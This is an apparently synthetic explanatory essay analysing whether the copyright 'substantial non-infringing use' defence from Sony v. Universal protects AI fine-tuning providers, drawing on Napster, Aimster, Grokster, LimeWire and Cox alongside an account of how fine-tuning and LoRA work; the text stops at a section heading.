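# Fine-tuning services and the substantial non-infringing use defence

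## The legal question and how a fine-tuning service works

The substantial non-infringing use defence is a rule of American copyright law. It protects a company whose product some buyers use to infringe copyright. If the product is capable of substantial lawful uses, supplying it is not, by itself, contributory infringement. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1984, in a case about home video recorders.

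AI companies now sell fine-tuning, a service that fits the rule awkwardly. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a small, chosen dataset so that it does one thing better. The customer starts with a general model, the base model, and ends with a specialised one, the variant. One customer may want a variant that sorts contracts, while another may upload a living author's novels to get a variant that produces close copies for sale. The legal question is whether the company that ran both jobs can defend itself over the second by pointing to the first.

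### Who can be liable

Direct infringement means doing the unlawful copying or distribution oneself. The customer who sells the copied novels is a direct infringer. The author can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The defence does not apply to direct infringement, so a provider that did the unlawful copying itself cannot use it.

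A company is liable for contributory infringement if it intentionally helps or encourages someone else to infringe. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* (2026), a suit by record companies against an internet provider, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The first is to show inducement, where the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as advertising its product as a tool for it. The second is to show that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it was not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" non-infringing uses. This second test is the converse of the 1984 defence, which applies when a product is capable of such uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough to prove intent.

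Vicarious liability falls on a party that can control another's infringement and profits directly from it, even if the party didn't know about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a venue owner whom courts held liable for infringing performances on the premises. The Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious liability part of the Cox dispute, so its 2026 decision didn't change the law on it.

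A safe harbour is a law that protects online services from copyright liability if they meet set conditions. Congress created four of them in 1998, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure for services that host users' material. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the infringing material, and the host must quickly remove it and tell the user who posted it. If the user objects, the host restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner goes to court. The host must also close the accounts of repeat infringers. Compliance is voluntary. A service that ignores the procedure loses the protection, but an owner who sues it must still prove one of the kinds of liability above.

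The defence belongs to copyright law and to patent law, from which the Court borrowed it in 1984. A variant built to make sexual images of a real person, or to write malicious software, may not infringe anyone's copyright. If it doesn't, neither copyright liability nor the defence to it applies, and other rules have to deal with the harm.

### A fine-tuning job, step by step

To start a fine-tuning job with OpenAI, a customer uploads a file in which each line holds an example prompt and the answer the customer wants, according to the company's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Ten examples are the minimum, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The provider then holds the entire dataset in readable form, tied to the customer's account. A reply on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, quotes a company policy of keeping the file until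 the customer deletes it. One employee could quickly read 50 examples, but that may not reveal whether the use is infringing, because a file of a novelist's chapters looks the same whether a pirate or the novelist uploaded it.

Some providers then screen the data automatically. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* describes a scan that drops any training image containing people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks for harmful content in both the training data and the tuned model's outputs. Filters like these can stop lawful work. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that a job had failed because the filter flagged the data for violence. The customer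 needed those examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories.

The provider then trains the model on its machines. For each example, they run the base model, measure how far its output is from the customer's answer, and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) to narrow the gap. The sample job in OpenAI's guide makes ten passes over a tiny file and finishes in about fifteen minutes. It used 1,700 tokens, the units in which providers count text, which are somewhat shorter than a word. The provider can watch error rates fall while the job runs. Error rates measure how closely the variant fits the data, but the provider can't tell from them what the customer intends to do with the variant.

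The arrangement also makes it harder to tell who copied what. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Break It Till You Make It*, describe a hypothetical in which Company A trains a general music model on recordings that include Ariana Grande's catalogue. Company B fine-tunes it on public domain melodies, and the resulting model generates something very close to one of Grande's songs. Each company has a good defence to a claim of direct infringement. Company A can say that it only turned music into numerical descriptions, and Company B never handled the recordings. A court might reject these defences, but a hosted service divides responsibility further, since the customer picks the data and the provider does the computing. Copyright owners depend more on secondary liability when it is harder to prove direct infringement by anyone who can afford to pay damages.

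After training, OpenAI tests the variant in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm, instructions for illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. It blocks the variant from use if too many answers in a category fail. Copyright infringement, the harm that the defence is about, is not one of the 13 categories, and most of the harms tested lie outside the defence.

OpenAI stores a variant that passes under its own model ID, along with intermediate versions from the last three passes over the data. It tells business customers that custom models are theirs alone to use. That promise makes sense for a company with trade secrets, but it also hides the variants from copyright owners. A takedown notice has to tell the host where the infringing material is, and a novelist whose books were copied has no way of finding a private variant. It is also unclear whether the hosting safe harbour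 covers a variant at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* (2020) describes the safe harbour as covering material that a service stores at the direction of its users. The uploaded dataset easily fits this description, but the variant is made from that dataset by the provider's machines.

What the provider can see at the last step depends on who ends up with the file. OpenAI keeps it, and the customer sends prompts to the variant through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Your data* states that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain both prompts and responses. OpenAI can therefore look at what a suspicious variant is doing and switch it off. Together AI, a cloud company that fine-tunes models whose weights are public, will also host the result, but the customer doesn't have to use its hosting. Stanford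 RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) explains that the customer receives a portable file and can copy it to other machines and run it there. If the customer does this, Together AI sees none of the prompts sent to those machines and cannot take the file back.

### LoRA and the price of a small job

The portable file is usually made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LoRA reduces the hardware needed, and therefore the cost.

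A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change every one. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the variant can compute with W + BA where the base model used W alone. B and A hold 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 (0.39%) of the count in W.

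The number 8 is the rank, which limits how complicated the change to W can be. A low rank is often enough for a narrow task. The sample code in Together AI's *Pricing* uses rank 8 to tune a model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes per number, such a model takes up about 16 gigabytes, while its add-on takes up tens of megabytes and is small enough to send by ordinary file transfer. LoRA reduces computation by much less than 256-fold, because the machines must still run the whole base model on every example. It mainly saves memory. A provider can also keep one copy of the base model running and attach a different add-on for each customer.

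A fine-tuning job with 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each and three passes over the data comes to 1.5 million tokens, because providers bill for every pass. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists LoRA training of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model with public weights, at $0.44 per million tokens, so the job would cost 66 cents. Training Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the largest model on the list at 2.8 trillion parameters, costs $32 per million, or $48 for the job. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists gpt-4.1-mini at $5 per million and gpt-4.1 at $25, or $7.50 and $37.50 for the job. Together AI charges at least $4.00 per job, with some models exempt, and bills separately by the minute if it hosts the variant afterwards. None of these prices depends on what is in the dataset.

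OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. The company's *Deprecations* page records that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and that existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, although they can keep using finished variants until OpenAI retires the base models. Some of those customers will presumably move to services built on public weights. If they then download their variants, the new provider, unlike OpenAI, cannot see how they use them.

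### The unit of analysis problem

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 300 produce variants with no lawful use. This scale is realistic, since OpenAI has reported that its customers trained hundreds of thousands of models. Across the whole service, 99.7% of jobs are lawful, and nobody would call the service tailored to infringement, but the lawful share is zero if we consider any one of the 300 variants alone.

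Both counts are correct, but they use different units of analysis. The unit of analysis is the thing whose lawful uses a court counts. It could be the whole service, one variant, or something in between, such as a single feature for imitating a named artist. The unit of analysis problem is that this choice can decide the case, but the test for tailoring does not settle which unit to use. The question hardly arose for earlier products because every buyer of a given video recorder got the same machine, and Cox sold all its subscribers the same kind of internet access. It arises for fine-tuning because a provider sells everyone the same service but delivers a different variant each time.

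There is a decent argument for counting the whole service. The provider designed the service but did not choose the 300 datasets. The wording of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion also points this way, since it refers to whether "the provided service" is tailored to infringement. And if courts may consider a small enough share of a product's uses, any seller could lose. Even a seller of video recorders could lose if the court considered only a recorder whose owner used it solely for piracy.

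The reply to that last point depends on the word "capable". The pirate's recorder could still have taped a programme for lawful viewing later, whatever its owner did with it. By assumption, none of the 300 variants could do anything lawful. Counting the whole service would also, oddly, allow a provider more such variants as it grows. With a million jobs, it could deliver 3,000 of them and still report that 99.7% of its work was lawful, though the other customers' contract-sorting does not help the authors whose books those variants copy.

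Much depends on this assumption, however. A variant made with LoRA still contains the entire base model, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of one novelist's prose will not usually stop it from drafting an email. A provider can therefore argue that almost every real variant has lawful uses. A copyright owner would have to answer that these remaining abilities are not "substantial" when nobody would pay for the variant to get them.

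Under Cox, a good deal of money depends on whether the unit is the service or the variant. If it is the service, a provider that knows about all 300 variants and does nothing is not contributorily liable, so long as it never encouraged infringement. If it is the variant, delivering a single one may be enough to prove the intent that contributory liability requires.

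## Sony v. Universal: the video recorder case of 1984

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in a California federal court in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Sony was the defendant here, though its music company was on the copyright owners' side in Cox. The Betamax's built-in tuner let it record one channel while its owner watched another, and its timer let it record while nobody was home. The studios argued that Betamax owners infringed copyright when they taped the studios' films and programmes, and that Sony was liable because it sold them the machine. They wanted damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against making and selling the Betamax.

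The studios sought no relief from the people who did the taping. The suit named one Betamax owner, William Griffiths, but he was a client of the studios' law firm. He kept his recordings of Universal's programmes only because the studios' lawyers asked him to.

Each side surveyed several hundred owners in 1978. Both surveys showed that most people used the machine mainly for time-shifting, or recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners did this at least half the time. Many also kept tapes, and the average owner had between 25 and 32.

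The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1981, reasoning that people bought recorders mainly to copy television and that almost all television was under copyright. It suggested that Sony might pay the studios a continuing royalty.

The Supreme Court nearly agreed. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices first voted five to four for the studios. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then began to doubt her vote, the Court heard the case again in October 1983, and she changed sides. Sony won five to four in January 1984. Justice Stevens (1984) wrote the majority opinion in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote the dissent. The United States had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10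 million by the time the case reached the Court.

### Why the moment of sale mattered

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the studios had to rely on earlier decisions, mainly *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur*, sold it to wholesalers and advertised it for public showing, and the Court held the company liable for the showings. Stevens thought the comparison failed because Kalem had supplied the copied work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine and the studios sent the programmes into people's homes.

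The Supreme Court also reviewed several lower court cases in a footnote. Courts had held racetracks, cocktail lounges and dance halls liable for the songs played by musicians they hired. Another liable defendant owned 23 chain stores and took 10% or 12% of the receipts of a record department that sold bootlegs. Landlords who charged a fixed rent and took no part in the infringement were not liable. The defendants who lost had an ongoing relationship with the infringer when the infringement occurred, and Stevens described them as able to control the use of the copyrighted works.

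Sony had no such relationship. Its only contact with Betamax users, Stevens wrote, "occurred at the moment of sale". The trial judge had found that no Sony employee dealt directly with buyers who recorded copyrighted programmes, and no evidence that Sony's advertisements had influenced the copies made by the witnesses. Once a recorder was sold, Sony could not find out what its owner taped or prevent the taping. The studios' case therefore rested on constructive knowledge, meaning that Sony should have known that some buyers would copy without permission. The Court found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis.

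For hosted AI, where the company runs the customer's variant on its own servers, the most important fact in the case is that Sony had no continuing relationship with its buyers. A copyright owner can argue that the Court created the defence only after distinguishing Sony from defendants who had such a relationship, and so the defence protects only sellers whose involvement ends at the sale. The opinion gives this argument some support, since it later describes Sony as a seller that "has had no direct involvement with any infringing activity".

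The argument is weaker since Cox, where the Supreme Court applied the 1984 test to an internet provider even though such a company goes on serving its customers while they infringe. The Court also acknowledged in 1984 that the lines between contributory and vicarious liability were unclear, and several of the older cases were decided on control and profit, which courts now treat as vicarious liability. Continuing contact may therefore hurt a hosted service mainly in a vicarious liability claim. Still, the Court observed in Cox that internet providers can't directly control how customers use their connections. A company that hosts a variant can switch it off, so a court might distinguish Cox.

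Stevens also mentioned a trademark rule that can make a manufacturer liable if it keeps supplying a merchant it knows is mislabelling the goods. He didn't adopt the rule, but he noted that the studios would have lost under it because Sony did not supply "identified individuals known by it to be engaging in continuing infringement". A fine-tuning provider that ignores a well-documented complaint about one customer might well be supplying such a person. However, Cox has largely ruled out this argument for contributory copyright liability by holding that knowledge is not enough.

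### The rule from patent law

The Court had no copyright precedent to follow, so it turned to the Patent Act. Section 271(c) makes a seller liable for supplying a material part of a patented invention if the seller knows the part is especially made or adapted for infringement. It exempts any "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use".

A staple article is an ordinary product with many uses. The dissent's examples are ink and paper for a patented printing machine, and dry ice for a patented refrigeration system. If the inventor of the printing machine could sue anyone who sold ink to an unlicensed user of the machine, ink sellers would soon need the inventor's permission to do business, and the patent on the machine would give the inventor some control over the sale of ink. The exemption prevents this. Because the section is about parts, patent courts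 have also had to decide when to judge a component separately from the larger product that contains it.

Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim. The studios had no patent or copyright in the Betamax, but if Sony were liable for selling it, they could have the machine banned or charge a royalty on every one sold. Either remedy would give them effective control of the trade in video recorders. He found it "extraordinary" to suggest that copyright gave this power even to all the country's copyright owners together, let alone to the studios.

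Only two copyright owners had sued, and together they owned well below 10% of television programming. A victory for them would have affected the viewers and producers of all the rest, some of whom welcomed home taping. The Court therefore added a condition that gets much less attention than the defence itself. A copyright owner cannot win a contributory infringement suit against a seller of copying equipment unless the relief would affect only that owner's works, or the owner speaks for virtually all copyright holders with an interest in the outcome.

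The majority conceded that patent and copyright law differ substantially, but relied on their "historic kinship" to justify borrowing the staple article rule from patent law. Blackmun objected that Congress had spent more than twenty years revising the Copyright Act, and that nobody in that time had suggested the rule was relevant to copyright. This is a fair criticism of where the rule came from, but it does less to weaken the reason for the rule. Blackmun himself accepted that liability for every typewriter, camera and photocopier used to infringe would block ordinary commerce.

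### Fair use and the "capable" test

The Court made two findings that are easy to confuse, one about the people who taped programmes and the other about the company that sold them video recorders.

The Court held that time-shifting at home is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The copying was private and non-commercial, and the studios had already invited viewers to watch the whole programme free of charge. For non-commercial copying, the Court required the copyright owner to show some meaningful likelihood of harm. The studios admitted that they had suffered none so far, and the trial judge considered their predictions of harm speculative. Most owners used the Betamax mainly for time-shifting, so much of its use did not infringe copyright.

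This finding doesn't automatically apply to a fine-tuning provider, because it depended on how television viewers copied and on the broadcasts being free. A customer who trains a variant on a living author's novels and sells the output is in a very different position.

The finding about the seller also applies to other products. Stevens wrote that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is widely used for legitimate purposes, and that it "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". He then asked whether the Betamax was capable of "commercially significant" ones. As Ochoa points out, these are three different standards in three consecutive sentences, and none matches the wording of the patent statute. The first requires that people already use the product lawfully, while a product with hardly any lawful users could meet the second. The Court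 declined to say how much use is commercially significant, because it thought time-shifting met that standard on any reading.

The majority also gave a ground for this result that did not depend on fair use. Some copyright owners had no objection to home taping, and recording their programmes was lawful for that reason alone. In Sony's survey, 7.3% of all Betamax use was to record sports, and officials of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they did not mind. An educational station in Los Angeles published a guide to which programmes viewers could tape. Of the 107 programmes in the spring 1978 edition, 62 were cleared for some home taping and 21 for taping without restriction. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, testified that taping was a real service to them.

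In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, a later case about file-sharing software, Justice Breyer (2005) estimated from the Sony record that roughly 9% of all recordings were authorised. He concluded that this was enough by itself to protect Sony, and that the fair use finding merely reinforced the result. If he was right, a product can qualify for the defence even when about nine in ten uses are unauthorised.

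The 9% figure is Breyer's calculation from a survey cited in the studios' brief, and the 1984 majority never adopted it as a threshold. Blackmun thought the evidence behind it was thin. Nobody had established that the sports leagues owned the copyright in their broadcasts or shown that anyone actually taped Rogers's programme. In the 2005 case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have required stronger evidence of lawful use than Breyer did.

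Breyer also read "capable" as requiring a plausible likelihood that lawful uses will develop, "not simply a theoretical" one, and he thought a figure like 10% might be too low if it never grew. On this reading, a provider would gain little by showing that a variant trained on one novelist's books can still draft emails, unless someone might plausibly choose it for that.

### The dissent's test

Blackmun, writing for four justices, would have measured how people actually used the product. The seller would not be liable if a "significant portion" of the use was non-infringing, but may be liable if virtually all of it infringed. Blackmun reasoned that when nobody would buy a product for its lawful uses alone, its manufacturer is deliberately profiting from infringement. The trial judge had declined to work out what share of taping was legal, so Blackmun would have sent the case back for that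 finding.

Justice Blackmun objected that the majority's test "essentially eviscerates" contributory infringement, since almost any manufacturer could think of some lawful use for a copying machine. He also thought the majority had confused liability with remedy. Its fear of giving the studios control over recorders made sense if they won a ban on sales, but a court could instead award damages or a royalty, or Sony might build a recorder that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programmes. His point about remedies has force, though a court-set royalty would still have let two studios collect money on machines that many people bought to tape other companies' programmes.

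A court that counted actual use would still have to choose the unit of analysis, either the whole service or one variant. However, counting actual use would make it harder to defend a variant by pointing to uses that are possible but never occur.

One of Blackmun's footnotes is more relevant to fine-tuning. He disregarded two other uses of video recorders, playing rented tapes and making home movies, because neither needed the built-in tuner and the studios had no objection to recorders without one. By the same reasoning, a court would disregard whatever the base model could already do, including the emails, and consider only the lawful uses that fine-tuning added. A variant trained to copy one novelist may have none. The majority did not adopt this approach, so a copyright owner could cite it only as an argument.

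### Downloadable models and hosted services

A base model that anyone can download is quite similar to a Betamax. Every user gets the same file and decides what to do with it, and the developer needn't have any contact with them afterwards. If a court banned the model's distribution because some people misuse it, everyone else would lose access too. The main difference is that Sony's machine contained none of the studios' programmes. If a model can reproduce long passages from the books in its training data, its developer has arguably supplied the work itself, as Kalem did, as well as the machine.

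A hosted fine-tuning service also resembles the recorder in that it is a general tool, most of its customers may have lawful purposes, and the customer chooses the material. But the provider receives that material, trains the variant and runs it each time the customer sends a prompt, whereas Sony never handled its customers' tapes. If the variant was trained to reproduce a novel, the provider is also delivering something that contains the novel in a new form, even though the customer supplied the original copy.

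Some services train a variant and then let the customer download it. Their contact can end at delivery, as Sony's did, and they can credibly say that they don't know what happens to the file afterwards. But by then they have already held the dataset and trained the variant themselves.

The majority's worry about control over a whole product is also much weaker for a hosted service. Banning the Betamax would have stopped the taping of everyone's programmes, not only the studios'. A novelist can ask a court to make the provider delete one variant trained only on her books. Other customers would keep their variants. The order would affect no other author's work, so she would meet the condition that the studios failed to meet. But if the customer has already downloaded the variant, deleting the provider's copy will not stop the customer from using it.

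## Napster and Grokster: services that stay in contact and sellers who encourage

Napster, a music-sharing service, dealt with its users each time they copied a song, whereas Sony had no further contact with its customers once they had bought a recorder. When record companies sued Napster, the courts had to decide whether the 1984 defence still helped a company that stayed in contact with its users.

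### Napster's index and its power to block

Napster's users installed free software and chose which songs on their computers to share. The songs stayed on those computers, and Napster's servers collected only the file names and combined them into an index of the songs available at that moment, according to *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. When someone searched for an artist or title, the server sent the internet address of a computer that had the song, and the song then went directly from one user to the other. The trial judge found that up to 87% of the files may have been under copyright, and ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the record companies' music.

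The appeals court largely upheld the order, but not because Napster had too few lawful uses. It thought the trial judge was wrong to count only the service's current uses, because the test in Sony is what a product is capable of. It also accepted that a company is not liable merely because its system lets people swap copyrighted songs.

Napster lost because of its own conduct. The recording industry's trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had closed the accounts of the people offering them, but the songs were still available. Sean Parker, a co-founder, had also written that the company needed to remain ignorant of users' real names because they were "exchanging pirated music". The Ninth Circuit held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it contributes to the infringement.

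This reasoning depended on Napster having all three of the index, the knowledge and the power to block users. Without the index, Napster could have done little with the industry's list, and without the power to block users, it could no more have stopped infringement than Sony could. The fair use finding in Sony didn't help Napster either. Some users downloaded songs they already owned on CD, which is a bit like time-shifting. But a Betamax owner watched the tape at home, while a song listed on Napster was available to millions of strangers.

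The court also found that Napster was probably vicariously liable, and held that the Sony defence does not apply to such claims. Napster benefited financially because more music attracted more users, and its future revenue depended on that growth. It had control because it reserved the right to close any account for any reason. The judges required it to use that right "to its fullest extent", but only over what it could see, the file names in its index. Napster asked to pay a royalty instead of obeying an injunction, much as Blackmun had suggested in Sony, but the court refused to give it an "easy out".

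A company that hosts fine-tuned variants holds the customer's entire dataset, so it can see much more than file names. Napster's holding on contributory liability is much weaker since Cox, but its holding on vicarious liability is still useful to copyright owners. Control would be easy to prove against a host. Financial benefit may be harder to prove, because a provider whose customers mostly sort contracts can argue that the chance to copy novels is not what attracts them.

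### Aimster: weighing uses and refusing to look

John Deep's service, Aimster, worked through AOL's instant messaging system. Its server matched people who wanted a song with people who had it, but its software encrypted everything they sent, so Deep could not see what they copied. The trial judge issued a preliminary injunction that shut the service down. Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, upheld the injunction for the federal appeals court in Chicago.

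Posner rejected both sides' readings of Sony. The record companies argued that Sony didn't protect services, which should be liable whenever they know of infringement. He agreed that a service's ability to prevent infringement counts against it, but did not think it decisive, because AOL's subscribers also sent each other some copyrighted files and policing them all might be very expensive. He thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest that knowledge of specific infringement was enough for liability. Aimster argued that it only had to show that lawful uses were possible. Posner replied that a seller would then be immune even if its customers used the product solely to infringe.

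Posner reasoned that a shop selling dresses to women it knows to be prostitutes is not an accomplice to prostitution, but that the owner of a massage parlour is one if the staff sell only sex, even though they can give massages. The comparison fits a narrow variant rather well. A model trained to reproduce one novelist can still draft an email, but if no customer ever asks it to, Posner would probably have treated it like the massage parlour.

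Posner's method was to estimate how much of the use was lawful and how much was infringing, then ask what it would cost to prevent the infringement. He himself suggested five possible lawful uses of Aimster, such as sharing songs by new bands that wanted the publicity. But the record companies had produced strong evidence of infringement, so Aimster had to show that people actually used it in such ways, and it had no evidence that anyone ever had. Even a service with real lawful uses would be liable if infringement was substantial, unless it could show that eliminating or greatly reducing the infringement would be "disproportionately costly".

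Suppose one in ten jobs at a fine-tuning service copied a living author's books. The small job priced earlier cost the customer 66 cents, so a $20 human review would plainly be disproportionate. An automatic comparison with a list of registered books might cost a fraction of a cent, and the provider would struggle to justify not running one. It could still object that the comparison would also block authors training on their own books, and under Posner's test that would weigh against requiring the comparison.

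Deep also argued that the encryption kept him from knowing what users copied. Posner held that wilful blindness is knowledge, so a person who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid learning the details is as much at fault as one who knows. He gave the example of a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car during the delivery. He added that encryption protects privacy and that offering it does not by itself make a company liable. But it was a practical mistake for Aimster, because a company that can't see how people use its service has trouble proving that any of them use it lawfully. The rule on wilful blindness has mattered less since Cox.

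Aimster also has some bearing on the unit of analysis. For $4.95 a month, members of Club Aimster could download any of the 40 most popular songs with one click, and those songs were always under copyright. Posner refused to separate the club from the free software because the club's fees were Aimster's only funding. If a fine-tuning company earned nearly all its money from a feature for copying named authors, a court could use the same reasoning to judge the whole service by that feature.

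### Grokster and the inducement rule

Grokster and StreamCast, the two companies in the 2005 Supreme Court case, gave away file-sharing software that didn't need a central index. Searches and files passed between users' computers without going through the companies' servers. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies and shared billions of files a month. A statistician working for the film studios and record companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted.

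The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies, which followed fairly logically from its decision in Napster. The software had lawful uses, and the companies had no specific knowledge of infringement at a time when they could act on it. They also had no control over users, so they were not vicariously liable. A company could apparently avoid Napster's liability by building a system that it could neither monitor nor control.

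The Supreme Court unanimously set this decision aside. Justice Souter wrote for the Court that Sony stops courts from presuming that a company intends infringement merely because it sells a product that some people misuse, but doesn't require them to ignore actual evidence of that intention. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if its statements or other active steps show that object.

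Inducement therefore largely avoids the unit of analysis problem. According to the Court's official summary, reprinted by FindLaw, the distributor is liable "regardless of the device's lawful uses". A fine-tuning provider that set out to attract infringers could not defend itself by showing that 99.7% of its jobs were lawful, although it would be liable only for infringement that its customers actually committed. But a provider does not induce infringement merely by knowing about it, or by offering ordinary technical support and product updates.

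Souter relied mainly on three kinds of evidence. One was that both companies tried to attract Napster's users as courts moved against Napster. StreamCast offered them a Napster-compatible program, and an executive wrote of being ready to "capture the flood" of 32 million people. StreamCast also drafted an advertisement asking where users went when the lights went off at Napster. The record did not establish whether the advertisement was ever published, but the Court treated the draft as evidence of purpose. Grokster put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it. Both companies also helped users who emailed questions about playing copyrighted films, though Grokster's founder said he often hadn't read the emails fully.

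Neither company had tried to build a filter. Grokster emailed warnings to some users after complaints but never blocked anyone. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help it monitor infringement, and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it thought were trying to do so.

The Court also considered that both companies sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so they earned more when people used it more, and most of that use was infringing. Souter acknowledged that this would not prove intent without the other evidence. That is sensible, because almost every business earns more when customers use its product more.

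He similarly limited the evidence about filters, writing in a footnote that a court could not find a company liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement" if its product had substantial lawful uses. Otherwise every manufacturer of a copying device would have to build in protection for copyright owners, and the Sony defence would give little protection. Under Grokster, the absence of a filter can support other evidence that a company intended to encourage infringement but cannot replace it. The case returned to the trial court, which ruled for the copyright owners in 2006.

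### Is 10% enough?

The Court decided Grokster on inducement, so it didn't need to rule on whether the software also failed the Sony test. Six justices discussed the question anyway and split three to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy joined Justice Ginsburg's opinion. Justices Stevens and O'Connor, who had both been in the Sony majority, joined Justice Breyer's.

Breyer and Ginsburg both started from the same expert's evidence, which classified 75% of the files on Grokster as infringing and 15% as likely infringing. Breyer took the remaining files, roughly 10%, to be lawful and compared that share with the 9% of authorised taping in Sony. Ginsburg pointed out that the expert had not said those files were lawful. He did not have enough information to identify them, let alone to tell whether sharing them was legal.

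She also thought the companies' other evidence was weak. The owner of a film archive had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through Grokster, but when questioned he said he had no understanding of Grokster and did not know of anyone who had shared one. The Sony decision had followed a full trial, and the studios that sued Sony owned only a small share of television programming, whereas the copyright owners suing Grokster allegedly controlled at least 70% of what its users exchanged. Ginsburg added that even a large number of lawful files could be insubstantial beside a much larger number of infringing ones.

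Breyer expected lawful sharing to grow, and listed research data, public domain films, free software and news broadcasts among the things people were starting to exchange. He worried mainly that Ginsburg's demand for proof would hurt inventors. If they needed business plans and profit forecasts to earn the defence, they would face long trials with unpredictable results. He also argued that judges are poor at settling technical disputes, such as the one in Grokster over whether filtering was easy. He therefore read Sony as protecting any product unless people will use it "almost exclusively" to infringe, while Ginsburg denied that Sony contained such a rule.

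Ginsburg's argument about the evidence was stronger than Breyer's, since a file cannot be presumed lawful merely because it is unidentified. Breyer's worry about uncertainty is more persuasive, but it matters less for fine-tuning. Grokster could not count what its users exchanged, whereas a hosted provider could, at fairly low cost, sample its own jobs to produce the sort of evidence Ginsburg wanted.

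Ginsburg and Breyer also disagreed about which uses to count. Ginsburg complained that the lower courts had not clearly separated the uses of Grokster's own software from those of file-sharing technology in general. Breyer looked at the future of "Grokster-type" software and thought it didn't matter whether Grokster itself wanted to develop lawful uses. Breyer's approach would protect almost any fine-tuning provider, because fine-tuning in general has so many lawful uses. Ginsburg's would require each company to defend its own service, which a small company selling mostly imitations of living authors might fail to do. Neither justice considered judging one customer's copy of the software separately.

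### LimeWire's filter

In 2006 Lime Wire LLC added a copyright filter to LimeWire, its file-sharing program. The filter could recognise known copyrighted files by their hash, a number computed from a file's contents, and block people from downloading them. But the company left it off by default. Its expert said this gave users flexibility. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, which lawyers usually call *Lime Group*, Wood (2011) considered the default a deliberate choice to let infringement continue, and ruled for the record companies on inducement without a trial.

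The company's other filters made this look worse. It had an optional filter for pornography and others to stop people from accidentally sharing private documents. When it opened its own music store, it blocked users from sharing the songs they bought there. These filters made it hard for the company to argue that filtering was impractical or that it objected to filtering on principle. Testimony also showed that it expected users to move to a rival program if it filtered more. The company complained that several record labels had refused to give it a list of their songs' hashes, but Wood did not think this excused the default setting.

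She gave little weight to the company's warning notice. Before downloading the program, a user had to choose between promising not to infringe copyright and admitting that he might. If he admitted it, the download stopped, but he could go back and change his answer.

Wood called the failure to use available technology "a strong indicator" of intent, which is stronger language than Souter's. She also relied on evidence that the company had tested its program by searching for a copyrighted Sinead O'Connor song, offered a "Top 40" search category, and bought Google advertisements that appeared when people searched for phrases like "replacement napster". The case is good evidence that a default setting can help prove intent, but not that it would have been enough by itself.

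Wood would not decide the ordinary contributory infringement claim without a trial. An expert had estimated that 98.8% of download requests were for files that were copyrighted or very likely to be, but she could not tell from the record whether LimeWire was capable of substantial lawful uses. Her decision suggests that it is hard to defeat the Sony defence by showing that most use is infringing, and that this is why copyright owners prefer to look for evidence of encouragement.

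### Advertising, galleries and filters on a fine-tuning service

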